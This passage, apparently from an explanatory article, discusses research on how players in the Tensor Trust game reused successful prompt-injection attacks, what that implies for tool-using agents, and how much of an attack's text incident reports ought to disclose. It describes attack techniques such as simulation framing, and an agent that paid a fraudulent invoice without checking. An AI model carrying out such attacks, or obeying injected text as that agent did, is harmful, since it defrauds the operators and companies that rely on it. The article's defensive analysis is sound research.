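The gap between 10.0% and 0.03% could partly reflect the quality of the texts that beat players, since most texts in circulation were failures. But being beaten by a text still raised a player's later use of it by 8.8 percentage points when the researchers compared players who had and hadn't received that text and allowed for its popularity. Players didn't use the attacker's other texts unusually often, so a friendship or shared chat group with the attacker is an unlikely explanation.

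In the near-misses, the model's reply began with "access granted" but included more text after it, so the game scored a failure. Most of these replies looked like successes to a reader who didn't know the purpose of the study, yet players reused the texts that produced them about as rarely as other failed texts. Players apparently chose which texts to copy by whether the game had scored a success, rather than by how impressive the result looked.

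Nearly all the reuse came from people who were already attacking others. Among players who had attacked nobody in the previous week, a successful attack was 0.4 percentage points more likely to be reused than a failed one. Among those who had made at least 50 attacks, the difference was 17.4 percentage points. Only six of the 3,244 attackers used a text they had received for their first attack.

Copied texts still accounted for a large share of successful attacks. Among the longer attacks that Chen and colleagues traced, texts that attackers had received before first using them made up 8.9% of all attacks but 23.2% of successful ones. Attacks with these texts succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to use.

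### What the game can show about agents

In Tensor Trust, people learned from the attacks, but the models kept nothing from one attack to the next, so the results can't show whether a compromise makes an agent easier to exploit. They do show that an owner who sees how an attack worked can often make the same kind of attack less effective. A deployed agent's operator would have to do the same.

The improvement probably won't be the same size for a company's tool-using agents. The models date from 2023 and had no email, files or payment tools, and each defence was a few instructions that its owner could rewrite in minutes. A company may need weeks to change an agent's permissions, but it can also make stronger repairs than rewording a prompt. Nobody came back to look after most of the breached accounts, and a company's agent won't get repaired either if nobody monitors it.

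The reuse rate is even less likely to apply outside the game, because the game rewarded players for attacking each other. An accounts department that falls for a fraudulent invoice has no reason to send the same email to another company. The relevant comparison is with people who already attack agents and read incident reports for ideas. A text that has worked is useful to them because an attack that succeeds once on a model often succeeds again.

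### How much of an attack should a report reproduce?

After an agent is compromised, its operator needs the exact text of the attack to rerun it and test a repair, and investigators need it to tell whether two companies fell for the same message. Players in Tensor Trust used attack texts to test their repairs. In 42% of breaches where the owner returned within a week, the owner then tried an attack from the same family on their own defence. But one owner's repair doesn't protect anyone else from a copy of the attack.

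Chen and colleagues propose testing several middle-ground measures. A report could describe the technique and the instruction it defeated without printing the attack text. It could release the text only after the owner has repaired the defence, much as security researchers delay publishing the details of a software flaw. A tool could let owners run the attack against a revised defence without being able to copy the attack. Operators of shared platforms could watch for very active accounts that reuse recently successful attacks.

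A description of an attack may still help attackers, even without the exact text. After a near-miss, players rarely reused the exact text, but they used a related one about as often as after a success. A detailed summary of the method could also lead to related attacks, while a vague one could slow repairs. Researchers could measure both effects by randomly showing owners the full text, a summary or a delayed copy, then tracking repairs and reuse.

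For now, it makes sense to give the full text of an attack to the people who can fix the weakness, including the model's developer, and to publish less. A public report can usually cover how the text reached the agent, its claimed source, the tool the agent used and the resulting harm. It can also include the success rate and the fix. Other operators can act on most of this without the exact wording.

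Withholding the text of an attack matters most when the attack depends on its wording, as with the texts in the Gray Swan competition that presented the conversation as a simulation. It matters much less for the invoice fraud, because any fraudster can write an email that gives a new account number. Other companies gain more from learning that an agent paid without checking than fraudsters gain from another example.
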